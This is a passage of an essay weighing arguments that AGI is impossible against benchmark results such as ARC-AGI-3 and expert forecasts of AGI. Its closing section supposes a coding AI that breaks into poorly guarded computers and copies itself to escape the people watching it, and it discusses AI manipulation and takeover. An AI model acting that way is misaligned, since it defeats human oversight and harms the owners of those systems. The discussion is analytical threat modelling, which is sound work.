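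They also make two concessions that leave the argument with little practical force. They compare the limits of algorithms to Gödel's proof that some true statements about numbers cannot be proved in any given formal theory, and say that such statements are exceedingly rare in practice. They also admit that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated imitation of an organism's behaviour from the real thing, in which case their argument "may be of no practical importance". They respond that their account explains more about living things, but even if it does, an employer would care only about the behaviour.

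### Have the models seen the answers?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI benchmark scores are unreliable, partly because of contamination, which means that the test material was in the model's training data. This is their reply to the many people who think rising scores already refute arguments of this kind.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored around 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that uses private code, leading models scored about 23% when it was released, though its problems are harder by design.

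The memorised solutions support the charge of contamination, but some of the flaws make a model's score too low, as when a test rejects correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't show that machines lack an ability. They think the audits weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but don't prove it impossible.

Similar evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper. Its first two versions consist of puzzles on coloured grids, which models receive as grids of numbers. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving one of these puzzles, correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned the colour code. The Foundation suspects that developers also train models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, so that even a secret puzzle is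 always similar to one the model has practised.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with fresh, secret and constantly renewed material would show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to being such a test.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games, 110 of which are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and must work out without instructions what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones.

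Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten completed every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game passed this test, although a typical person could not solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a fairly typical successful human needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

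(h / a)²,

up to a maximum slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as the human therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and the average for each game cannot exceed 100%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for September 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives those for December.

| Date | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's earlier reasoning |
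| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up also preserves its private reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of one game with these settings, while no leading model had got past the first level under the standard set-up. The standard set-up is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the other seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people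 remember what they were thinking a move ago.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote the rules of each unfamiliar game as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of play.

This is a problem for Landgrebe and Smith's statistical argument, which treats a model as a function that doesn't change after training. A model that works out the rules of a game while playing it can adapt to a situation that its training data didn't contain. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns this way. It runs without internet access, tries short series of actions and records in files which rules it has confirmed and which ideas it has ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without being trained on the test games. But Frieder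 built the system for this contest, so some of the credit belongs to its human designer.

The results also count against the idea that an algorithm can use only what someone has listed for it, since no one tells the model what any object in a game is for. They are less relevant to whether an algorithm can want anything, because the official instructions at launch told each model that its goal was to win.

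These results call for caution because the worlds are tiny and nothing in them changes until the player acts, unlike on a busy street. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, which could explain part of the rise between March and September. Special preparation can make a large difference. With software built by a team at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without that software. However, practice on similar games can fully explain a score near 100% only if it produced skills that carried over to private games designed to be different.

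### Larger worlds

The evidence from richer environments is older and more modest. In November 2025, Google DeepMind presented SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It completed some tasks in games it hadn't been trained on, including the Viking survival game ASKA, and did so more often than its predecessor. It still had trouble with long, multi-step tasks.

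In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that controls wheeled robots with arms. The robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though they made many mistakes. As the company added more homes to the training data, the robots did better in new ones. With about a hundred homes, they did nearly as well as robots whose training had included the test home. If every new home were unpredictable in ways that training in other homes could not help with, adding more homes should not have improved the results that much.

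### What would count as evidence

A single machine that coped with an open-ended environment as well as people do would refute Landgrebe and Smith's claim that every future machine will fail. Failures could not prove the claim, however many there were, but they could make it more plausible, especially if they followed the right pattern.

Models failed in this way when ARC-AGI-3 launched. The best models of March 2026 could already do a great deal of programming and mathematics, but they scored almost nothing on simple games that many people finish in under ten minutes. Within six months a newer model had nearly solved the test. Either models got better at handling unfamiliar situations in general, or developers prepared them for this kind of game.

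ARC-AGI-4 should help decide between these explanations. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The most informative scores will come from models released before anyone outside the foundation had seen the format. If models that score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 drop to almost nothing again, their skill at one set of unfamiliar games will have carried over very little to another, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect. If they do well immediately, preparation for the test can't be the reason.

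For robots, the corresponding measure is how much worse they perform in unfamiliar homes than in familiar ones. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would gain support if that gap stopped shrinking no matter how many homes a robot trained in, while people could still manage in a stranger's kitchen.

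## Is behaving like a person too hard to learn by computation?

Landgrebe and Smith hold that no program could act as people do. A different argument is that even if such a program exists, nobody could find it in a reasonable time. The fullest version is a mathematical proof by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They conclude that creating human-level minds is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a decoy.

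### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³. Otherwise they call it intractable. The table shows how long a computer running a billion steps a second would need.

| Size of input, n | n³ steps | 2^√n steps | 2^n steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
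| 50 | 0.0001 seconds | under a millionth of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | 0.001 seconds | a millionth of a second | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 second | 3 seconds | over 10^284 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 40 trillion years | over 10^2,993 years |

Faster machines hardly help in the last column, where a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more units of input in the same time. The third column also counts as intractable, although it is quick for inputs of up to about a thousand. A method that takes n^100 steps counts as tractable, although it needs 10^100 steps when n is 10.

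P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a tractable method. NP is the class for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as anyone can check a completed Sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for it would give us a tractable method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that no NP-hard problem has a tractable method.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

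Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a program that behaves like a person. Ingenia can collect examples that each pair a situation with something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors and come from exactly the right source. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that human thought is a form of computation, so at least one suitable program exists.

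A situation is a string of n zeros and ones, and a behaviour is a shorter or longer string of fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might display in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice is human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, a random choice is human-like 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Ingenia's program would need to act human-like only 1.01% of the time.

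Ingenia needs only a small probability of finding such a program, as long as neither that probability nor the margin shrinks faster than one over some fixed power of n. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no tractable method can meet even this standard. They infer that the task must be at least as hard for real engineers, who have messier data and higher ambitions.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on the difficulty of a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver is given examples, each a string of n bits with a one-bit label, and must determine whether some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

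These two cases are very different, but telling them apart is hard. Van Rooij and colleagues base this claim on a theorem in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022).

Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour. Someone could use it to solve the puzzle as follows.

1. Give the method the puzzle's examples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
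2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

For instance, a program that guesses at random will rarely get more than 5,150 out of 10,000 labels right, so a program that gets 5,500 has almost certainly found a pattern. Each step is fast, so a fast way to learn human behaviour would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance fast. If Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, then Ingenia's task has none either.

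### Does the assumption still stand?

Hirahara's theorem uses a method that makes random choices, so the conclusion needs an unproven assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The assumption is that even programs that make random choices and occasionally make mistakes can't solve every NP problem quickly.

AI systems have recently settled several related questions, so the assumption needed checking again. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported on 28 November that the P versus NP question was still open. Four days earlier, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it slightly when both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue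 of P ≠ NP.

The refuted hypothesis said, roughly, that the time needed to solve a standard NP-hard problem grows exponentially, as in the table's last column. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on that hypothesis. But they also say that the resources needed will become "astronomical" at human levels of complexity, and the theorem alone doesn't show at what size that happens. The growth could be more like the third column, in which case whether the resources are astronomical would depend on whether human situations are closer to a size of 1,000 or 10,000.

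If someone proved that P = NP, the theorem would lose its basis. Engineers might still gain nothing because, as Basu and Sabin point out, the proof might not supply a method fast enough to use.

### Whose behaviour is it?

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that some patterns are too hard to learn but denies that the proof is about people. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, the letter D stands for the distribution of situations and human responses to them, but in their proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly.

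The difference matters in step 1 of the procedure above, which gives the learning method examples from an arbitrary puzzle. Ingenia's method might work on human behaviour but fail on the puzzle, and then the proof would not reach the contradiction it relies on.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. Every step still holds, so the argument would show that no computer can feasibly learn to label those photographs, though neural networks have been doing so since 2012. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

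Human behaviour has a lot of structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. For example, a chess player nearly always makes a legal move, which rules out most responses before any learning starts. A learner whose inductive bias suits this structure could succeed even though it fails on most of the distributions the proof allows.

The no-free-lunch theorems have the same gap, between their average over all possible problems and the problems people actually have. But van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on patternless data. In the first case of Perfect-vs-Chance, a short, fast program predicts every label. Replying that the world is simple is therefore not enough, because a simple process such as encryption can produce data whose pattern a learner can't find. Someone who thinks machines can learn human behaviour must also claim that a learner can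 find its regularities.

There is good evidence that many patterns in human behavior can be learned. Children find enough of them to learn a language, and language models predict human text far better than chance. Neither fact proves that everything people do is learnable, but the theorem was supposed to rule out learning even much less than that.

### The trouble with a very low bar

Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard just above chance to avoid the objection that it was too demanding. Such a low standard strengthens the theorem for arbitrary distributions but makes the conclusion much less plausible for human behaviour.

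Suppose there are only two possible behaviours, one of them human-like in each situation, and one situation in a hundred is a greeting. A program that has learned to return greetings and otherwise guesses at random succeeds in 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 50.5% of situations, which is half a percentage point better than chance. That margin doesn't shrink as situations get longer. To show that Ingenia's task is impossible for human behaviour, one would therefore have to show that almost nothing people do, including greeting each other, is predictable.

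A program that can only say hello isn't AGI. A theorem that set a much higher standard might be true of human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved one.

They might object that current systems succeed only in simple situations. They predict that rigorous tests will always expose large differences between these systems and people, and cite several studies that found some. These differences are real, but they may be the wrong thing to measure. Under the formal definition, a program fails whenever it does something no person would do, even something better. AlphaGo Zero, for example, would lose marks for any Go move that no human would consider. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people but doesn't require it to behave like them.

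### Attempts at repair

According to Guerzhoy, the most direct way to mend the proof would be to define human behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is NP-hard, but nobody has such a definition. Restricting the proof to distributions that a computer can sample quickly isn't enough, because some of these are full of strings that no person would ever produce. Guerzhoy says van Rooij has presented this restriction as significant.

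Another way would be to find some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps their behaviour includes the results of very scrambled calculations. For example, someone might encrypt a message with a one-time pad, a secret list of random digits used only once. No learner could predict the result without the pad, but neither could another person, so this doesn't prevent a learner from matching human abilities. People also usually do long calculations on paper, and learning may be easy if the data include the intermediate steps or a program that does the same calculation.

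Guerzhoy also argues that the theorem doesn't give a minimum for the difficulty of the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier by supplying perfect data, but harder by requiring a method that works for every distribution. We can't say whether the real task is harder or easier than the one in the theorem without knowing which change matters more.

Guerzhoy's criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original proof. Van Rooij and Guest stand by their conclusion. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* reports their warning that research based on AI models will "never be an adequate substitute for understanding and replicating human thought". Their new article relies on the 2024 theorem and doesn't answer the point about distributions.

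Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If human minds are physical, then a physical process on Earth produced them. If producing them were intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth.

Evolution must have found human intelligence in far fewer than 2^1,000 steps (about 10^301), unless it was extraordinarily lucky. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms and is about 10^17 seconds old, so even if every atom had taken 10^15 steps a second, the total would be only about 10^82. But evolution's search could still have been far too long for any engineer to repeat, and it didn't learn from recordings of human behaviour. The argument is therefore better evidence against the impossibility of AGI than for any particular method of building it.

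### Hard cases and typical cases

If a class of problems is NP-hard, no fast method solves every case, assuming P ≠ NP, but most cases may still be easy. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. For instance, someone planning a dinner might require that Ann or Bob comes and that Bob or Carol stays away. SAT is NP-hard in general, but if every condition offers only two options, ruling out one forces the other, and a computer can quickly follow the consequences through the whole list.

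Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to a similar result about planning. In 1994 Tom Bylander studied problems in which each action requires certain facts to be true and changes some of them. He proved that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP. With n facts there can be 2^n states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs, takes 2^n − 1 moves with n discs, or about 18 quintillion with 64.

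But many planning problems have shortcuts. To rearrange n stacked blocks, a robot can put them all on the table and then build the new stacks, which never takes more than 2n moves. Finding the shortest plan can be much harder, but a warehouse robot may not need it. People don't find perfect plans in the worst cases either, so Bylander's theorem limits them as much as it limits machines.

*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues that finding proofs is inherently difficult because the general problem is provably complex. The paper concedes that this would matter less if the cases people care about turned out to be easier, and that a machine resolving a longstanding open question would be highly relevant. That has now happened. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge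 used Anthropic's models to prove a general form of the hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. This result does not make finding proofs any easier in the worst case.

However, typical cases can also be hard. Encryption, for example, works only if most keys are hard to guess. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than this evidence allows when it says that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or people. A proof that typical human tasks are hard for every learner would be very important, but worst-case theorems don't prove this.

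### Problems that no program can decide

Other arguments appeal to problems that no program can solve even with unlimited time. Max Schlereth argued in 2025 that AGI faces an "infinite choice barrier", meaning that every program falls short of the best answer on some decision. Schlereth derives this from Rice's theorem, which Majumdar uses to show that no program can always recognise AGI. But a theorem about what programs can verify doesn't show what they can do. Even if the barrier is real, it rules out only perfection, which people don't achieve either. Schlereth replies that people can step outside a fixed set of symbols, as Einstein did when he abandoned absolute time. But Einstein explained relativity by combining existing symbols in new ways, which programs can also do. Schlereth also admits that people who decide such questions may be wrong. To exclude machines but not people, the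 argument would need evidence that brains do something no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that they do, but nobody has found a task that people can reliably do and that is provably beyond every program.

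## What should the argument change in forecasts of AGI?

Forecasters usually choose a range of things people can do and estimate when a machine will do them, rather than when it will excel at all possible tasks. METR's *AGI*, an overview of definitions, includes a 1997 definition that covers "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" in which people would otherwise need human intelligence. A proof that no system can be good at everything gives no reason to change forecasts about ranges like this one.

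### What forecasters ask about

About 1,900 people have contributed to the estimate in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on a website that collects forecasts. The full criteria also appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market. A single system has to be able to:

- pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to unmask it
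- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions, when equipped with suitable robot parts
- get at least 90% on average in a large set of exam questions, and at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The system must also be unified enough to do things like explain its answers or report its progress on the car. As the definition states, at least some people can do everything on the list. A theorem about tasks that nobody can do is therefore irrelevant to the question.

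Surveys of experts use wider ranges. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. The group asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked others the same about every occupation. Both sets of researchers had to ignore parts of jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as being eligible for a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

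The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) leaves out physical work. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system has to outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour, so it could fail at a tenth of a lawyer's useful non-physical tasks and still qualify.

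*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two milestones and gives the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. A company reaches the first milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher, when it would rather have its AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

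| Forecast | Made in | What AI must do | Date by which the chance is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Outdo the best human AI researchers | During 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Outdo top experts at virtually all tasks | Around the end of 2027 (35–65% before 2028) |
| Metaculus | Late 2026 | Pass the four tests | April 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Do every task | 2047 |
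| Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | Outdo most professionals at most non-physical tasks | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Do every occupation | 2116 |

Not all forecasts of AGI name tasks. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which makes nine predictions for the next twelve months. The last is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and judged two of the previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong. Lee asks how anyone could grade this one. A reader who took "AGI" to mean universal intelligence could call the prediction mathematically impossible, while one who had the Metaculus tests in mind might think it only a few years early.

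### How much the wording matters

The researchers' dates for the two questions in the AI Impacts survey were 69 years apart, even though the questions seem almost equivalent, since jobs are made up of tasks. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from a difference between the two groups. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why researchers gave later dates for the automation of all occupations than for the automation of all tasks. Before answering the question about occupations, researchers had to consider particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name one that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about examples may have made full automation seem harder. Some may have included physical work only when asked about jobs, or answered as if full automation required employers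 to adopt the machines. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Even with the definition fixed, the forecasts depended heavily on the form of the question. When researchers in the survey named a year for a given probability, the 50% date for "every task" was 17 years away. When they estimated probabilities for given years, it was 34 years away.

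Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets easier tests than the four-test question written by Barnett (2020). In October 2025, the estimate was August 2027 for the easier question and October 2033 for the four-test question. Estimates also change when the wording stays the same. The four-test estimate was April 2030 in early 2025, and it was April 2030 again by late 2026.

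The blog Planned Obsolescence warns that a small change of definition can double or triple a forecast of a few years. By the blog's standard, AI research is fully automated if firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow the company's progress by less than 25%. Suppose the company would progress at speed 1 with the best human researchers alone, 2 with AI alone, and 4 with both. It has reached Lifland and colleagues' first milestone, because AI alone is faster than people alone. But firing the staff would slow its progress by 50%, so it is still far from the blog's standard.

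Experts have also tended to predict dates that were too late, at least for mathematics and programming. In 2023 the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Three years later, as Scott Aaronson described, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. Computers can check answers in both fields, so the experts may have been less wrong about other kinds of work.

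### How many experts answer "never"?

None of these forecasts includes a count of experts who think AGI will never exist. The AI Impacts method could not have produced one, because Grace and colleagues fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a curve that always climbs towards 100%. Someone who believed AGI was impossible would look like someone who expected it in the very distant future. A few such people may partly explain dates like 2116.

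The Forecasting Research Institute comes closer. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The other 20% includes the chance that AGI arrives later, never arrives, or arrives without most of the panel agreeing that it has. A typical expert on this panel therefore probably puts the chance of "never" below 20%. The 2050 date in the table leaves out this 20%. Including it would move the 50% date to roughly 2057, though combining medians this way is only approximate.

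In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave 1.7% to dates after 2199 on the harder question, which again covers both "never" and "very late". They gave 2.2% to dates after 2200 on the easier question. It would be odd to think machines more likely to fail the easier tests for two centuries, so these small percentages are probably too rough to be very informative.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports a more widely quoted number, from a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up large language models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Those researchers doubted one method. LeCun also doubts it but still expects machines to surpass people.

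### A forecast with the argument included

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that by 2030 machines will match experts on a specific list of tasks, including looking after toddlers and repairing old houses. The forecaster then becomes certain that the no-free-lunch theorems are true. The forecast should stay at 50%, because a machine could match experts on every task in the list and still do no better than chance on patternless problems.

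Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no program can cope with an open-ended environment is different, since toddlers and old houses are full of surprises. If the forecaster comes to think there is a 5% chance that this claim is true, and the original 50% assumed that it was false, the new forecast is

0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 0% = 47.5%.

If the 50% already allowed for the possibility, the forecaster shouldn't subtract it again.

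The same 5% has a slightly larger effect on forecasts for later dates. A 90% chance by 2060 would fall to 85.5%, and the chance that machines ever match experts on the list could be at most 95%.

The 5% should also change as time passes. If 2030 passes without success, the probability that programs can't do it rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 10%. If 2060 passes too, it rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 34%. One success on the whole list would reduce the probability to zero.

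The claim that slow experiments and scarce data hold AI back would justify later dates in forecasts of AGI, but not a lower probability that it is eventually achieved.

### Impossible, already here, or due by 2028

In 2026, people following AI closely could read that AGI was impossible, that it already existed, and that it might arrive before 2028. These claims are easier to reconcile than they seem.

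In *Why AGI is impossible*, the mathematician David Bachman defines AGI as the ability to do anything a human might do at a computer. He argues that models learn best from consistent rewards. Programmers can agree on whether code works, and doctors can usually agree on a diagnosis, but artists don't agree on what makes a painting good. A model that gets conflicting rewards learns to produce something average, so he concludes that AI will never do everything people do. He recommends that "AGI" refer only to tasks on which professionals agree, and expects AI to do very well at many of these.

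The argument about art is weak. Human artists learn without any consensus too, and a model need not average conflicting tastes if its input specifies whose taste to satisfy. Bachman also attributes the problem partly to current training methods, which could change.

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist concluded that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems that are generally intelligent (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, as reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They don't require AGI to surpass people. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, they set out three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem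 solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They judged that leading models had reached the first two. They assumed that human beings have general intelligence, so their case doesn't address LeCun's view that nobody has it.

Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that benchmarks measure particular abilities under controlled conditions, and that success on them does not entail general intelligence. He also complains that people have redefined AGI in terms of economic value or test scores, which leaves out generality. Chen and colleagues can answer that we judge people on similar evidence. But we can infer more from an olympiad medal when a person wins it, because we already know that people who can win one can also remember what happened last week.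 We have to check whether machines have such abilities, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

Chen, Lifland and Bachman could all be right. Today's models could have roughly the breadth of a capable person, their successors could outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and it could be that no model will ever be as good as the best artists. But Landgrebe and Smith also mean AGI in the broad sense, so if they are right, Chen and Lifland are both wrong.

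### What people still disagree about

People can agree on a definition of AGI and still disagree about when it will arrive. Lifland and colleagues' second milestone is an AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their biggest reason is METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone before 2029.

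Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that evidence about AI research supports only the first milestone. People with longer forecasts usually doubt the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman work in every other field, because AI may need data from those fields that takes a long time to collect. METR's estimate can't settle this. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have shown that one exists.

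The part of the limitation argument that forecasters should take seriously concerns how far skill in one kind of work carries over to others. Richards's doubts about protein folding and conversation concerned the same question. A forecaster who thinks that little carries over should give less weight to news about programming and mathematics when predicting progress in medicine or plumbing.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, forecasts a later date for a different reason. In a November debate with Kokotajlo, published in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median date for full automation was 2040. They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find ways to make better use of a fixed supply of chips and data, the improved systems find more, and the process continues until something like ten years of progress takes six months.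 Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that the improvements would continue for that long, and gives the scenario a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. He thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not, and that weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data would then disappear quickly.

Erdil still expects AI to advance. By the end of 2027, he expects it to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo agree that even Erdil's probability is high enough that a serious plan is needed.

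Hassabis has the most demanding definition, and told an audience at Davos in January that there was a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade. Kahn reports that Hassabis thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary, and listed learning from a few examples, learning continuously and better long-term memory among the gaps. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks current models are less useful at work because they lack basic learning abilities. These weaknesses are much better reasons for caution than a theorem about all possible tasks, because researchers can test whether new models still have them.

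Past accuracy doesn't yet show whose AGI timelines to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected them later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for the rest of the economy.

### Does limited intelligence mean little danger?

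In the 2022 interview, Richards said he was less worried about runaway self-improvement because an AI that was very good at writing AI code might not be good at anything else. He thought it could design a successor that was better at coding, but not one that was smarter "across the board". He also doubted that such a system would know how to escape human control, because manipulating people is, in his view, a separate skill that someone would have to build in.

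This isn't reassuring, because a system needs only the skills that some harmful plan requires to be dangerous. For example, a coding system might break into poorly guarded computers and run copies of itself there. It would have to know that people were watching its own server and would object to what it was doing, but it wouldn't have to be charming, predict how proteins fold, or do laundry.

Richards has a better case about AI taking control permanently. Such a system would have to keep power stations and chip factories running and deal with opponents who changed their tactics. If it couldn't do one of these, people might be able to stop it. A narrow range of skills in AI systems therefore gives people some protection against the worst outcomes, but less against theft or sabotage.

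How much protection a limited range gives depends on how narrow it is, and the limitation argument doesn't set a useful bound on that. Richards accepted that a machine's range could be as wide as a human's, and people with a human range of skills have committed frauds and started wars. He also thought a coding AI might produce other AIs that were good at other things. If so, a coding AI that isn't skilled at manipulation may be able to build another AI that is.

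He said he would change his mind about what larger models could achieve if nobody could find strange behaviour in them, however hard they tried. That would be a reasonable test of reliability, but it is too strict as a test of danger, because a model that behaves strangely on some tasks can still be good enough at others to do harm.

Ability alone doesn't make a system dangerous either, since it might not be inclined to do harm or might reliably do what people intended. According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about this too, including about how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice.

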